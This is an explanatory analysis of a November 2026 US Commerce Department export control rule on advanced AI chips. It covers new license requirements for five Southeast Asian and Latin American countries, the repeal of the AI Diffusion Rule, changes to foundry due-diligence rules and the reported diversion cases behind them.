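In the November 2026 rule, BIS also generally requires sellers to get a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. This control is simpler than the restriction on rentals because it depends on where the chips are going rather than on what the seller knows about a data center's customers. All five countries were in the middle group under the AI Diffusion Rule, but under the 2023 rules most buyers there needed no license.

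### What needs a license

The requirement covers advanced computing items and related software and technology. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies to items going "to or within" the five countries, so it also covers transfers inside each country. A company in Jakarta that sells 500 used H100s to another company in the same city needs a US license, even if the chips arrived lawfully in 2024. A company that keeps its chips and uses them as before doesn't need one.

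The license requirement is a destination-based control, so the seller's knowledge doesn't matter. A server maker that ships to a Malaysian hospital without a license violates it even if the company checked the hospital thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

This is roughly how the position in Malaysia changed, leaving aside license exceptions and the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS was not enforcing:

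| Buyer in Malaysia | License needed before November 19, 2026? | License needed now? |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud company | Generally no | No, if the sender meets the reporting requirements |
| Malaysian, Japanese or German company | Generally no | Yes |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | Yes |
| Any data center, including a US company's, that will supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP | Generally no | Yes |

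Malaysia is also one of the world's main centers for packaging and testing chips, so many chips pass through it on their way to customers elsewhere. BIS kept the license exception for manufacturing, which should let many factories keep receiving chips without individual licenses.

The burden on other buyers depends on how BIS reviews their applications. In its summary of the rule, BIS promises case-by-case review for data centers that serve Chinese companies but doesn't say how it will review ordinary buyers in the five countries. The 2023 rules offer some guidance, since BIS put the new requirement in the same part of the EAR. Under those rules, BIS presumed approval for most buyers in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. If it does the same for Malaysia, most honest buyers will face a delay rather than a refusal. Case-by-case review would make them much less certain of getting a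 license.

BIS treats Chinese companies' subsidiaries differently, normally refusing them licenses under the headquarters test. Exporters used to need a license only if they found a reason for one, such as a Chinese parent company, but now they need one unless they find a reason they don't.

The requirement took effect on November 19, three days after the public first saw it. BIS included a 30-day clause, lasting until about December 19, for shipments already on their way. The clause is conditional, and BIS usually limits such relief to goods that a carrier has already loaded, or is about to load, to fill an actual order. A Thai company that ordered servers in October for delivery in January would probably need a license, even if it had already paid for them.

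### The exclusion for US companies

No license is needed if the chips are going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) describes this as an exclusion for US companies operating data centers, but BIS words it more broadly, so a US drug company with its own small cluster in Singapore should also qualify.

The exclusion applies only if the exporter, reexporter or transferor reports the transaction. That party will often be the server maker, but a large cloud company that ships its own servers abroad would have to report them itself. Reporting is much less of a burden than applying for a license, because BIS learns where the chips are going but doesn't have to approve the shipment first. A seller that fails to report may have shipped without a license it needed.

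The exclusion gives US cloud companies a considerable advantage. Suppose an American company and a Malaysian company each plan to install 10,000 H100s in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore with many data centers. The American company can take delivery as soon as the servers are ready, but the Malaysian company has to wait for a license from BIS. At $2 per chip per hour, it would lose about $43 million in rental income during a three-month wait. It would also struggle to promise customers a starting date, or to persuade a bank to finance the building, before it knew whether it would get the chips.

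A Japanese or German operator in Johor is in the same position as the Malaysian one. It could put the same chips in Osaka or Frankfurt without a license, as long as it didn't serve Chinese companies above the threshold, so it might build there instead.

Some local companies will probably respond by working for American ones. A Malaysian company could own the building and supply the power and cooling while a US cloud company owns the chips. The local company would still earn rent, but the US company would decide who used the computing power.

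The exclusion is less clear when a foreign company rents space for its own servers in a data center run by an American company, such as Digital Realty. Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion as covering US-headquartered "ultimate consignees or end users". If a Malaysian bank has its servers delivered to such a data center, the bank is the end user, but someone might argue that the American landlord is the consignee. BIS should state explicitly that the bank isn't exempt, which is probably what it intended, since otherwise anyone could avoid the requirement by renting from an American company.

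BIS presumably trusts US companies more because US authorities can investigate them more easily. That is reasonable for a company like Microsoft, which has far more to lose than to gain from smuggling, but less so for a small company registered in the United States last year.

### Why BIS chose these five

To explain its choice, BIS describes the five in its summary as countries "which present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and a few paragraphs later calls the risk "unacceptable". Neither passage includes evidence about any particular country or a method for measuring the risk. BIS's press release does not mention the five countries.

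The five countries are additions to a longer list. Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates are not among the five because BIS restored the 2023 license requirements for them in the same rule.

The inclusion of Malaysia and Singapore is the easiest to explain. Malaysia has attracted many data centers in a few years, and Singapore is a trading hub where companies often buy servers that will operate elsewhere. Megaspeed, a cloud company under investigation in Singapore and the United States, has a subsidiary in Indonesia. US officials were reportedly considering license requirements for Malaysia and Thailand as early as July 2025.

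Brazil's inclusion is much harder to explain, because the country is far from China and has been less prominent in public accounts of chip smuggling. One possible reason is that TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is Chinese, has planned a very large data center in northeastern Brazil. But that would be a concern about Chinese companies using chips in Brazil, which BIS addressed separately, rather than about people moving chips out of the country. BIS has not explained its choice, so this is only a guess.

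Politics seems to have affected the timing. Stan (2026), in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*, cited a report by the news site Semafor that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put off adding Singapore several times, until his department was criticized. If that is right, officials saw Singapore as a risk well before the Megaspeed scandal, which mainly made further delay harder.

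### The evidence of diversion

Prosecutors have brought at least two cases involving these countries. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and Singapore's government did not know at the time whether they had stayed there. In November 2025, the US Justice Department charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. It alleged that they had shipped 400 A100s, an older chip, with a total TPP of about 2 million, equivalent to roughly 130 H100s.

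A court had not yet tested these charges. Even if proven, they would show only that smugglers had used these routes, not that a large share of the chips in Malaysia or Thailand went missing. The alleged front company in the American case was in Florida, so smugglers might also try to use the new rule's exclusion for US companies, by claiming that an American shell company would run a data center in Bangkok.

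The accusations against Megaspeed are far larger in scale. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that the company allegedly funneled over $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments to Chinese firms through its regional subsidiaries. At roughly $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server's cost, that would be nearly 190,000 chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections.

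Reports differ on what Megaspeed allegedly did with the chips. Ng (2026), in *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*, wrote that the company was accused of buying chips and rerouting them to China. Stan linked the company to renting out chips in data centers abroad, which was generally lawful at the time. The $7.5 billion figure does not separate the two activities, so it is not an estimate of how many chips reached China.

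Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary in an inquiry requested by the FBI. According to a Straits Times report that Ang cites, they found unused server racks with no AI chips in them, which suggests that the chips were never installed at the site. This is suspicious if the company had told its suppliers that the chips were going to that site. But empty racks don't show where the chips went. They could be in China, in another Southeast Asian data center or in a warehouse.

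Malaysia's government did not seem to know how many chips had left the country. On November 13, three days before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs officials whether anyone had re-exported chips from the country and, if so, whether the re-exports were legal. Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship American AI chips since July 2025, so whether a shipment broke Malaysian law may depend on its date.

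Any direct sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Malaysia may have violated the headquarters test, but nobody diverted the chips if the subsidiaries still have them.

There is good reason to think that smugglers have tried to use Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and some reason to suspect that they have tried to use Indonesia. The amount smuggled is very uncertain, which makes it hard to judge whether a license requirement that affects every local buyer is proportionate. The requirement could still be justified, because BIS was responding to a risk and smugglers try not to leave evidence.

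The license requirement now lets BIS ask an unfamiliar buyer about its owners, building and power supply, and attach conditions to the license. But a license doesn't stop anyone from moving the chips elsewhere six months later. To prevent that, BIS needs inspections or help from the local government.

### Adding more countries

Smugglers who can no longer order chips through Malaysia might also set up a company in the Philippines, where most buyers still don't need a license. BIS has allowed for this by letting the Commerce Secretary add countries to the list.

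The Secretary must first consult either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, but does not need the agreement of either. The Secretary does not have to consult the Treasury, which BIS credited with helping to write the rule, or the Defense and Energy Departments, which normally help review export license applications.

This could let the government react within days or weeks instead of spending months on a new rule. But an investor planning a data center in the Philippines or India now has to consider that the government could impose a license requirement before the chips arrive. The Secretary could also use the threat of a listing in trade talks that have little to do with diversion, or avoid listing a country for diplomatic reasons. Lutnick's reported delays over Singapore suggest that the second possibility is realistic.

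A listing may affect a country's chip designers as well as its data centers. Under the foundry rule of January 2025, a factory must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless it can show otherwise. In the November 2026 rule, BIS gave designers fewer ways to overcome this presumption if they are in places where AI chips require a license. A Singaporean startup that designs an advanced processor for cars could find it harder to get the chip made in Taiwan.

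### The threat to countries that tolerate evasion

BIS also threatened governments directly. It said the Commerce Department would monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, which could include countries outside the five, and would consider several consequences:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new license requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system
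- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies or individuals involved

A lower status could do more damage than a license requirement for chips, because it could affect trade in many other goods. Singapore, for example, has been in Country Group A:6, whose members can receive some sensitive items under license exceptions. Import restrictions would be an even bigger step. BIS can't normally impose them under the EAR, so the government would have to use another law, such as the one that lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security.

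It is unclear what a government has to do to avoid "tolerating" evasion. In most countries, breaking US export controls is not a crime. Singapore investigates companies for offenses under its own laws, such as making false declarations about servers. If a Singaporean company told its own authorities the truth and then shipped chips to a buyer that the United States would have refused, Singapore might have no grounds to prosecute it, and BIS might see that as tolerance. Malaysia's permit requirement is one way to avoid this problem, because it makes at least some unauthorized re-exports illegal under local law.

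### How the governments responded

Singapore's digital and trade ministries said in a joint statement that they were talking to affected companies and to US officials about the scope of the requirement, including how to "facilitate trusted access" for Singaporean companies, AsiaOne reported. They called the country a trusted business hub and said they did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws.

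Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, repeated the request for trusted access at a Semafor conference in San Francisco. She had raised it with Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state. The ministries did not define "trusted access", but one possible model is validated end user status, under which BIS vets a company once instead of reviewing every order. That would remove much of the disadvantage for established Singaporean operators while still letting BIS examine unfamiliar buyers.

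Teo also said that Singapore has about 6,000 US firms and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have set up activities there. These companies may be the least affected, since chips sent to them should fall under the exclusion.

The two governments disagree about who has been slow to investigate. According to Ng, Singapore's home affairs ministry said that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its inquiries despite repeated requests. It complained especially about a separate case involving Super Micro, an American server supplier with an office in Singapore. Teo declined to discuss the complaint at the conference and said there was still a strong basis for cooperation. If the ministry is right, the new requirement deals with only part of the problem, because investigators in each country hold records that the other needs.

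Malaysia told its data centers that they must comply with the US rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia has a lot to lose from a confrontation with the US because its data centers depend heavily on American chips.

Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the country was prepared for the requirement. "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment of these goods," Kirida said, and promised to scrutinize companies more closely, especially data centers. Indonesia was more noncommittal, saying it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it might affect operations and investment, Ang reported.

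### The effect on data center investment

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, and analysts quoted by CNA warned that tighter scrutiny of AI chips could slow the sector's growth. That total is not an estimate of what Malaysia might lose, because much of the money has gone into buildings and equipment that already exist, and not every data center uses advanced AI chips.

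In 2023 and 2024, the American companies Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle announced plans to invest a total of about $17 billion in Malaysia. Their projects should qualify for the exclusion, unless they supply too much computing power to Chinese companies. Projects run by local and third-country operators are most at risk, particularly any that were counting on Chinese customers, because they face both of the new controls.

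The requirement has applied since November 19, but operators may be hoping for changes. "It's still an interim rule," said Serene Nah, who heads Digital Realty's Asia-Pacific business, the day after BIS released it. A company that waits for a revision could lose months if BIS doesn't make one.

Closer oversight could arguably also help these countries. Some sellers and banks may have avoided new Malaysian companies because they had to vet them without help from BIS. A license would show that the US government had reviewed the buyer and approved the sale, though it would not protect a seller that ignored signs of smuggling. Honest operators could find it easier to get chips and loans if their competitors could no longer profit from diversion.

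This argument is plausible only if BIS decides quickly and approves most honest applicants. Its licensing backlog in the spring is not encouraging, and the requirement will bring in many more applications. If a Malaysian company has to wait six months and an American competitor doesn't have to wait at all, a better reputation will do little to make up for the delay.

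## What the November 2026 rule removed and what it kept

Besides adding new license requirements, BIS used the November 2026 rule to remove most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the EAR, as it had promised in May 2025. It kept two parts that it still needed, restored the 2023 country requirements, and tightened a separate rule for companies that make and package chips.

### From announcement to repeal

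BIS announced the rescission on May 13, 2025, and completed it 18 months later. It dated its press release Sunday, November 15, 2026, and filed the rule for public inspection the next day, when anyone could read it but it did not yet have legal force. The rule was published in the Federal Register on Thursday, November 19, and took effect the same day. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, gives the citation as 91 FR 74970 (volume 91, page 74970). The 60-day comment period ends on January 19, 2027, presumably because the sixtieth day, January 18, is a federal holiday.

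Publication, which GAO had found missing in May 2026, ended companies' legal duty to follow the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. A bank financing a data center in Warsaw, for example, no longer has to ask whether the next chip shipment breaks that rule.

A repeal normally applies only to the future, so it does not by itself make an unlicensed shipment from June 2025 lawful. But BIS wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", and a later administration would find it even harder to punish a company for breaking a requirement that BIS had disowned and then deleted. The remaining risk of punishment seems small for sales to ordinary buyers, but larger for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries, because BIS says the 2023 headquarters test applied to them throughout.

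### What BIS removed

Gayed writes that BIS rescinded the "entire" rule. Morrison Foerster is more accurate in saying that BIS removed most of it. These are the main provisions that BIS struck out:

- the worldwide license requirement for the most advanced chips
- the national allocations and the other limits on computing power by country
- Artificial Intelligence Authorization, the license exception for companies in the allied group, and the list of 18 allied destinations
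- Low Processing Performance, the license exception for small quantities
- classification 4E091 for model weights, along with the foreign direct product rule for weights trained abroad and the related red flag for cloud providers

The other chip provisions depended on the worldwide license requirement. The two exceptions were ways for buyers to avoid it, and the allocations set the point at which BIS would start refusing applications. Once BIS removed the requirement, these provisions had almost no purpose. The hypothetical cloud company in Warsaw can now buy 10,000 H100s, or 100,000, without a license, a certificate or a share of a Polish allocation, as long as it has no Chinese parent and does not rent too many of them to Chinese companies.

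The removal of 4E091 affects AI developers more than chip buyers. A US company can now store the weights of its best closed model in a data center in Abu Dhabi without a 4E091 license or the security measures that BIS had attached to such storage. Other export controls can still apply, including the catch-all controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. The conditions that BIS set in January 2026 for chip sales to China, which were never part of the AI Diffusion Rule, also restrict what some buyers can do with weights.

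The 2025 control worked mainly through its security conditions, which would have made theft harder even though a thief does not apply for an export license. Developers already have a strong commercial reason to protect their weights, but their interest in security may fall short of the public's, because they would not bear most of the harm if someone used a stolen model to attack a power grid.

### Data center validated end users

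It is less clear what happened to validated end user status for data centers. BIS created it in 2024, before the AI Diffusion Rule, to "facilitate quick and reliable" exports (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Simply rescinding that rule would therefore have removed only the national and universal versions and restored the original program.

Gayed describes a bigger change. In his itemized list, he says that BIS removed the whole data center framework from section 748.15 of the EAR. Elsewhere he says that BIS erased the "cap structure", which fits a return to the 2024 program. BIS did amend part 748, but either change would have required that, and BIS does not mention validated end users in its summary of the rule. The itemized list is more specific, so BIS probably removed the whole program, but an investment newsletter is weak evidence for this.

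The answer matters most to large operators in places where chips still need a license. A company in Singapore or Saudi Arabia that hoped to pass one thorough review and then order freely would have to apply for individual licenses instead. BIS would also have to create something new, or revive something it had just deleted, to grant Singapore's request for "trusted access."

### The older country requirements return

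According to Morrison Foerster, BIS replaced the worldwide requirement with the earlier license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added the five new countries to them. The 2023 version exempted allies and partners such as Israel.

This is roughly where the most advanced chips need a license because of their destination, leaving license exceptions aside:

| Destination | License needed because of the destination? |
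|---|---|
| China, Russia, Iran and other D:5 countries; Macau | Yes |
| Other D:1 or D:4 countries, such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Kazakhstan | Yes |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, unless the chips are going to a US-headquartered company and the sender reports the transaction |
| India, Israel, Switzerland, Poland, Mexico, Turkey, South Africa and the Philippines | No |
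| Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No |

On paper, the eight countries in the fourth row benefit most clearly. All were in the middle group under the AI Diffusion Rule, but an Indian company, for example, can now buy several times India's old national allocation for a single site without asking BIS. Since May 2025, however, many buyers in these countries had been ordering chips as if the limits did not exist, so they mostly gain certainty, which still matters to a company that has to sign a 15-year lease on a building.

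Even German and Japanese companies gain a little, because they no longer have to sign a certificate.

The return to the 2023 requirements removes the quantity limits for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates but keeps the license requirement. The exclusion for US companies applies only to the five added countries. An American cloud company can therefore send 20,000 B200s to Malaysia, which BIS considers an unacceptable diversion risk, after doing little more than reporting the shipment, but it needs a license to send the same chips to its own data center in Abu Dhabi. This difference is odd. BIS may have a good reason for it, such as wanting to keep leverage over the very large projects in the Gulf, but does not give one in its summary.

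The headquarters test still applies everywhere. In the new rule, BIS describes it as a requirement that exists "at present", which should help prevent another argument like the one over Chinese subsidiaries in May 2026.

### The exception for manufacturing

BIS kept Advanced Compute Manufacturing, the license exception for companies in the chip supply chain. Now that the worldwide license requirement is gone, companies don't need the exception in Germany or Mexico, but it still matters in countries where a license is required, such as Malaysia and Vietnam.

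Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes AI chips, a company in Malaysia packages and tests them, and a company in Vietnam builds them into servers for a customer in Texas. The shipments to Malaysia and Vietnam would normally require a license, but the chips can move along this chain without one if each company meets the conditions of the exception. If the Malaysian company sells some of the finished chips to a local data center, that sale needs a license, because the data center is using the chips, not manufacturing anything.

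Keeping the exception also ends the confusion that Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association described in June 2025. Companies can now use it without worrying that BIS will delete it with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### The worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule

The other surviving provision, which is less visible and probably more important, is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing items, in section 734.9(h). BIS revised that rule in the AI Diffusion Rule and added a second foreign direct product rule for model weights. It has now deleted the model weights rule.

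A B200 shipped directly from Taiwan to a Norwegian company in Oslo is therefore subject to the EAR. The destination does not itself create a license requirement, but the sender must still comply with the controls on end uses and end users.

The restriction on renting chips to Chinese companies depends on BIS not having gone back to the 2023 version of the foreign direct product rule. That version covered chips going to countries in the D groups, or to companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau. The Norwegian company fits neither description. Under that version, a seller in Taiwan could have argued that a foreign-made chip going to Oslo was outside US jurisdiction, even if the seller knew that a company in Shenzhen would rent it. This would have left a large gap in the new restriction, since TSMC makes so many of these chips in Taiwan.

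The worldwide scope also makes it easier to add countries to the license list. If the Commerce Secretary adds the Philippines, foreign-made chips going there will already be subject to the EAR, so BIS will not need to extend the foreign direct product rule first.

BIS removed the global quotas but still claims authority to regulate nearly every advanced AI chip in the world. The burden falls on companies that have no obvious connection to the United States. A Swiss university that sells its old H100s to a French startup does not need a license for France, but it does have to consider who owns the startup and whether it is on the Entity List. Many such sellers probably do not know this.

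### The presumption for chip factories and packagers

BIS also changed the foundry rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which it had published a day after the AI Diffusion Rule.

The rule applies to front-end fabricators and packaging companies. Front-end fabricators, such as TSMC and Samsung, make circuits on silicon wafers. Packaging companies cut up the wafers, connect the pieces and enclose them, sometimes combining several pieces into one chip. Both usually work to another company's design and may know what the chip will do only from what that company tells them.

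According to *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, BIS therefore requires them to presume that a logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers if it uses the "16/14 nanometer" manufacturing process or a more advanced one, or has non-planar transistors. This covers far more than AI chips, including processors in modern phones, laptops and many cars.

In 2025 there were three main ways to overcome the presumption:

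1. **The designer's status.** An approved designer, which BIS has vetted and listed, or an authorized designer, which meets certain interim criteria, attests that the chip is below the performance thresholds.
2. **The factory's own check.** The factory packages the chip itself, outside D:5 countries and Macau, and verifies how many transistors the finished chip has, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes.
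3. **An approved packager's check.** A packaging company on BIS's approved list verifies the number of transistors.

The basic limit for the transistor checks is 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, while Apple's A17 Pro, a phone processor from 2023, has 19 billion. Counting transistors is a crude way to identify an AI chip, but a designer can lie about a chip's purpose much more easily than hide its size from the manufacturer.

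### Which designers lose the transistor checks

*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean trade newspaper, gives the most detailed account of the change. Factories and packagers can no longer use either transistor check if the designer or its ultimate parent is located in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five added countries. In those cases, only the route through the designer's own status remains.

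Suppose a startup in Singapore designs a driver-assistance chip with 12 billion transistors. Samsung makes it on a 5-nanometer process in South Korea, and an approved Korean company packages it. Until November 2026, the packager could confirm that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors and ship it to Singapore without a license. Now, unless the startup becomes an approved or authorized designer, the packager has to treat the chip as a data center AI chip regardless of its transistor count, and needs a license to ship it to Singapore.

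The startup has until December 31, 2026, to apply for approved status, only six weeks after the November 2026 rule took effect. BIS's April rule, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), moved the deadline from April 13. Applicants may count as authorized designers for 180 days after the new deadline. BIS said in April that the extension would give it more time to process applications, and it expected only about 20 additional approved designers as a result. It may now receive many more applications from companies that never needed approval before.

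Israel, which has a large chip design industry, is in D:4, so on 이's description its designers would lose both checks. But BIS wrote in its summary that the change affects designers in destinations that "face a license requirement" for AI chips, and Israel does not face one because it is also in A:6. BIS's description should carry more weight, and under it Israeli designers would keep all three routes.

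### Why BIS closed these routes

According to 이, BIS wanted to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and having AI chips made in South Korea or Taiwan. Such a company could split its design into several smaller chips, each with fewer than 30 billion transistors, so that every chip passed the check and the buyer could use them together later. Vetting the designer addresses this better than counting transistors because it can reveal who is behind the design.

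The same change hurts ordinary companies much more than it does front companies. Most of the designers that used the transistor checks were small and medium-sized firms without approved status. Korean packagers could also lose work, since they are six of the world's 24 approved packagers.

Chinese designers of consumer chips may be the most affected. In 2025 Xiaomi launched a phone processor with about 19 billion transistors, reportedly made by TSMC. A chip of that size could have passed a transistor check. Without that check, the factory must presume it is an AI chip, and BIS would normally refuse a license to send such a chip to China. The closed routes tested a chip's size, not its use, so 商傳媒's *美國防堵AI遠端存取漏洞 新加坡與大馬等五國晶片出口管制升級* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, is imprecise when it says that factories can no longer cite consumer use to avoid the controls for designers from certain countries.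 The effect on a phone company could still be much the same.

### The license requirement behind the presumption

Saif Khan had claimed that the foundry rule lost its force when BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide license requirement. BIS denied this, but its April 2026 rule shows why the question arose. When BIS explained the presumption in that rule, it referred to section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), the same provision that contained the worldwide requirement.

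BIS has replaced the contents of that provision with requirements it does intend to enforce. If TSMC made an AI chip for Tencent and sent it to China, the restored D:5 requirement would clearly apply.

But the presumption has become weaker elsewhere. It determines how a factory classifies a chip, but the factory still needs a license only if the destination, recipient or end use requires one. A factory could send a French startup's processor to France without a license even if the processor were presumed to be an AI chip. Someone hiding a Chinese owner would therefore do better with a front company in Paris than in Singapore, and the factory would have to discover the connection itself.

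## The two regimes compared, and the "AI Diffusion 2.0" label

BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so its practical effects are partly guesswork. But the rule's text is detailed enough to work out how BIS would have treated a particular sale. The table below compares six transactions under both rules.

Each chip has the TPP of an H100, about 15,800, so an order of 20,000 chips totals 316 million TPP. The middle column assumes that BIS was enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule as written and that all its compliance dates had passed. In both columns, the buyers have no Chinese parent and are not on the Entity List. Except in the fifth row, their data centers rent no more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

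| Transaction | AI Diffusion Rule as written | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips to an Indian operator in India | License, with a presumption of approval while India's allocation lasts; no license for each order if the operator has national validated status | No license |
| The same to a Malaysian-owned operator in Malaysia | As for India | License; no fixed quantity limit; review policy unclear |
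| The same to a US cloud company's site in Malaysia | No license for each order if the company has universal validated status and stays within its limits; otherwise a license | No license if the sender meets the reporting requirements |
| The same to an Emirati operator in the United Arab Emirates | As for India | License, probably with a presumption of approval; no fixed quantity limit |
| A Chinese company rents 2,000 chips from a Japanese operator | In practice, no license | License, reviewed case by case, except for recommender systems |
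| A US developer sends the weights of a leading closed model to an Indian company | License, with a presumption of denial | No license |

### The four chip sales

The Indian operator gains the most, because it can now simply place its order. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, that order would have used 40% of India's allocation for 2025 to 2027, and a second order of the same size would have left only about 10,000 H100s for the rest of the country.

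For Malaysian buyers, the comparison depends on the size of the order. BIS now requires a license for 20,000 chips, but it has no fixed limit and could also approve 200,000. For small buyers, the Trump administration's rule is stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration called burdensome. A Malaysian university that wanted 100 H100s could have used the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small quantities without notifying BIS in advance. BIS has deleted that exception, so the university's supplier now needs a license.

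The US cloud company's position in Malaysia has improved a lot. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company with universal status could keep at most 7% of its computing power in any one middle-group country, so it would have needed the equivalent of about 286,000 H100s in total before it could put 20,000 in Malaysia. A smaller company would have needed a license that counted against Malaysia's allocation, in competition with local buyers. The November 2026 rule does not limit the share of its computing power that a company can keep in one country. According to Stan, the exemption depends on monthly reports.

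The result for the United Arab Emirates assumes that BIS restored the presumption of approval that had applied to most buyers there. Morrison Foerster says that BIS restored the earlier license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, but does not say whether BIS also restored that presumption. If it did, the Emirati operator is better off than under the AI Diffusion Rule, because no allocation can run out. Either way, the chip agreements between the US and Emirati governments may matter more than the formal review policy.

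### The rental in Japan

The 2,000 rented chips have a total TPP of 31.6 million, more than two and a half times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Whoever sends the chips to the data center, or reassigns them to the Chinese customer, therefore needs a license, assuming the sender knows about the customer and the rental is new.

BIS set no comparable threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule. If the Japanese operator had bought its chips under the exception for allied companies, its certificate would have barred it from renting them to a Chinese company to train a model with at least 10^26 operations. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, 2,000 chips would need about four years to do that much training:

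10^26 ÷ (2,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.25 × 10^8 seconds

The customer would probably never have come near the limit, because reaching it within a year would have taken about 8,000 chips, roughly ten times the number that now triggers a license requirement. The certificate also did not stop the operator from renting out chips to run finished models.

Accounts differ on how far the AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted overseas chip rentals. TechSpot wrote that the rule would have treated leasing restricted chips overseas to Chinese customers as a violation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, described only "limited steps" toward restricting cloud access. Carnegie's description is closer to the text of the rule, which would have stopped a Japanese operator from helping a Chinese company train one of the world's largest models but left most commercial rentals unrestricted.

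### The model weights

The last row concerns a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. No open model has matched it, so the exemption for matched models does not apply. BIS would have applied a presumption of denial because the recipient was headquartered outside the allied group.

Now that BIS has deleted the control on weights, the developer needs a license only if a more general control applies. This is the largest reduction in scope among the six transactions.

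### What BIS regulates under each rule

The two rules have opposite defaults. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS required a license for the most advanced chips everywhere, with exceptions, the most generous of which covered companies from 18 allied places. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) compared the rule's three groups of countries to "First-Class, Coach, and No Ticket". Under the November 2026 rule, buyers generally need no license unless BIS has listed their country.

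The worldwide license requirement of 2025 applied only to the most powerful category of chips, while the remote-access restriction also covers the category just below it.

BIS also changed what it regulates about remote use. In 2025 the limit depended on the size of the model a customer trained. BIS now regulates how much computing power Chinese customers receive, whatever they use it for (apart from recommendations). Operators should find this easier to check, because they know how many chips they have rented out but often can't see what a customer is training. But the requirement also covers a lot of harmless work.

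Data center security requirements have almost disappeared. In its summary of the November 2026 rule, BIS mentions nothing like the security standards it had set for validated companies. It could attach such conditions to individual licenses, but a US cloud company in Malaysia does not need a license.

### Fixed limits and official discretion

The AI Diffusion Rule's national allocations were crude, but a company could check how much of an allocation was left, calculate how many chips it might get, and plan around that. A Malaysian company now faces no fixed limit, but it can't count on getting any particular number of chips. Its prospects depend on how BIS judges its application, and perhaps on relations between the US and Malaysian governments.

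Wang (2026) wrote in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that the new rule gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick "wide discretion" over which buyers will face more safeguards. BIS's summary describes a power to add countries, not individual buyers. But listing a country affects nearly every buyer there except American companies, and BIS then decides those buyers' applications one by one, so Wang's description is fair in practice.

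The contrast is only partial, because BIS also had plenty of discretion under the AI Diffusion Rule. It could refuse validated status or double a country's allocation. The November 2026 rule also contains one very important fixed number, the threshold of 12 million TPP. Unless BIS raises the threshold, it will cover smaller and smaller clusters as chips improve. The national allocations had the same weakness.

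Naming risky countries instead of trusted ones should cause less diplomatic trouble overall. The United States named only five countries as diversion risks in 2026, whereas in 2025 it left about 150 off its list of close allies. Being named is a more pointed accusation, however, and a short list is easier to evade because it shows smugglers where BIS is not yet reviewing orders.

### Whether "AI Diffusion 2.0" is a fair description

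It is unclear who first called the November 2026 rule "AI Diffusion 2.0", or what they meant by it. The nearest published phrase is "cut-down AI diffusion rule", in the August 2026 headline of Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, which referred to a proposal BIS had not yet released. The label could be an accusation of hypocrisy, since the administration had called the original rule "disastrous", or praise from someone who liked the Biden approach.

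There is a reasonable case for the "AI Diffusion 2.0" label. BIS again requires licenses for countries that are not US adversaries, and all five newly added countries were in the middle group under the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule. BIS still relies on the worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made chips that it first claimed in that rule, and it still gives American companies easier terms abroad than their local competitors get.

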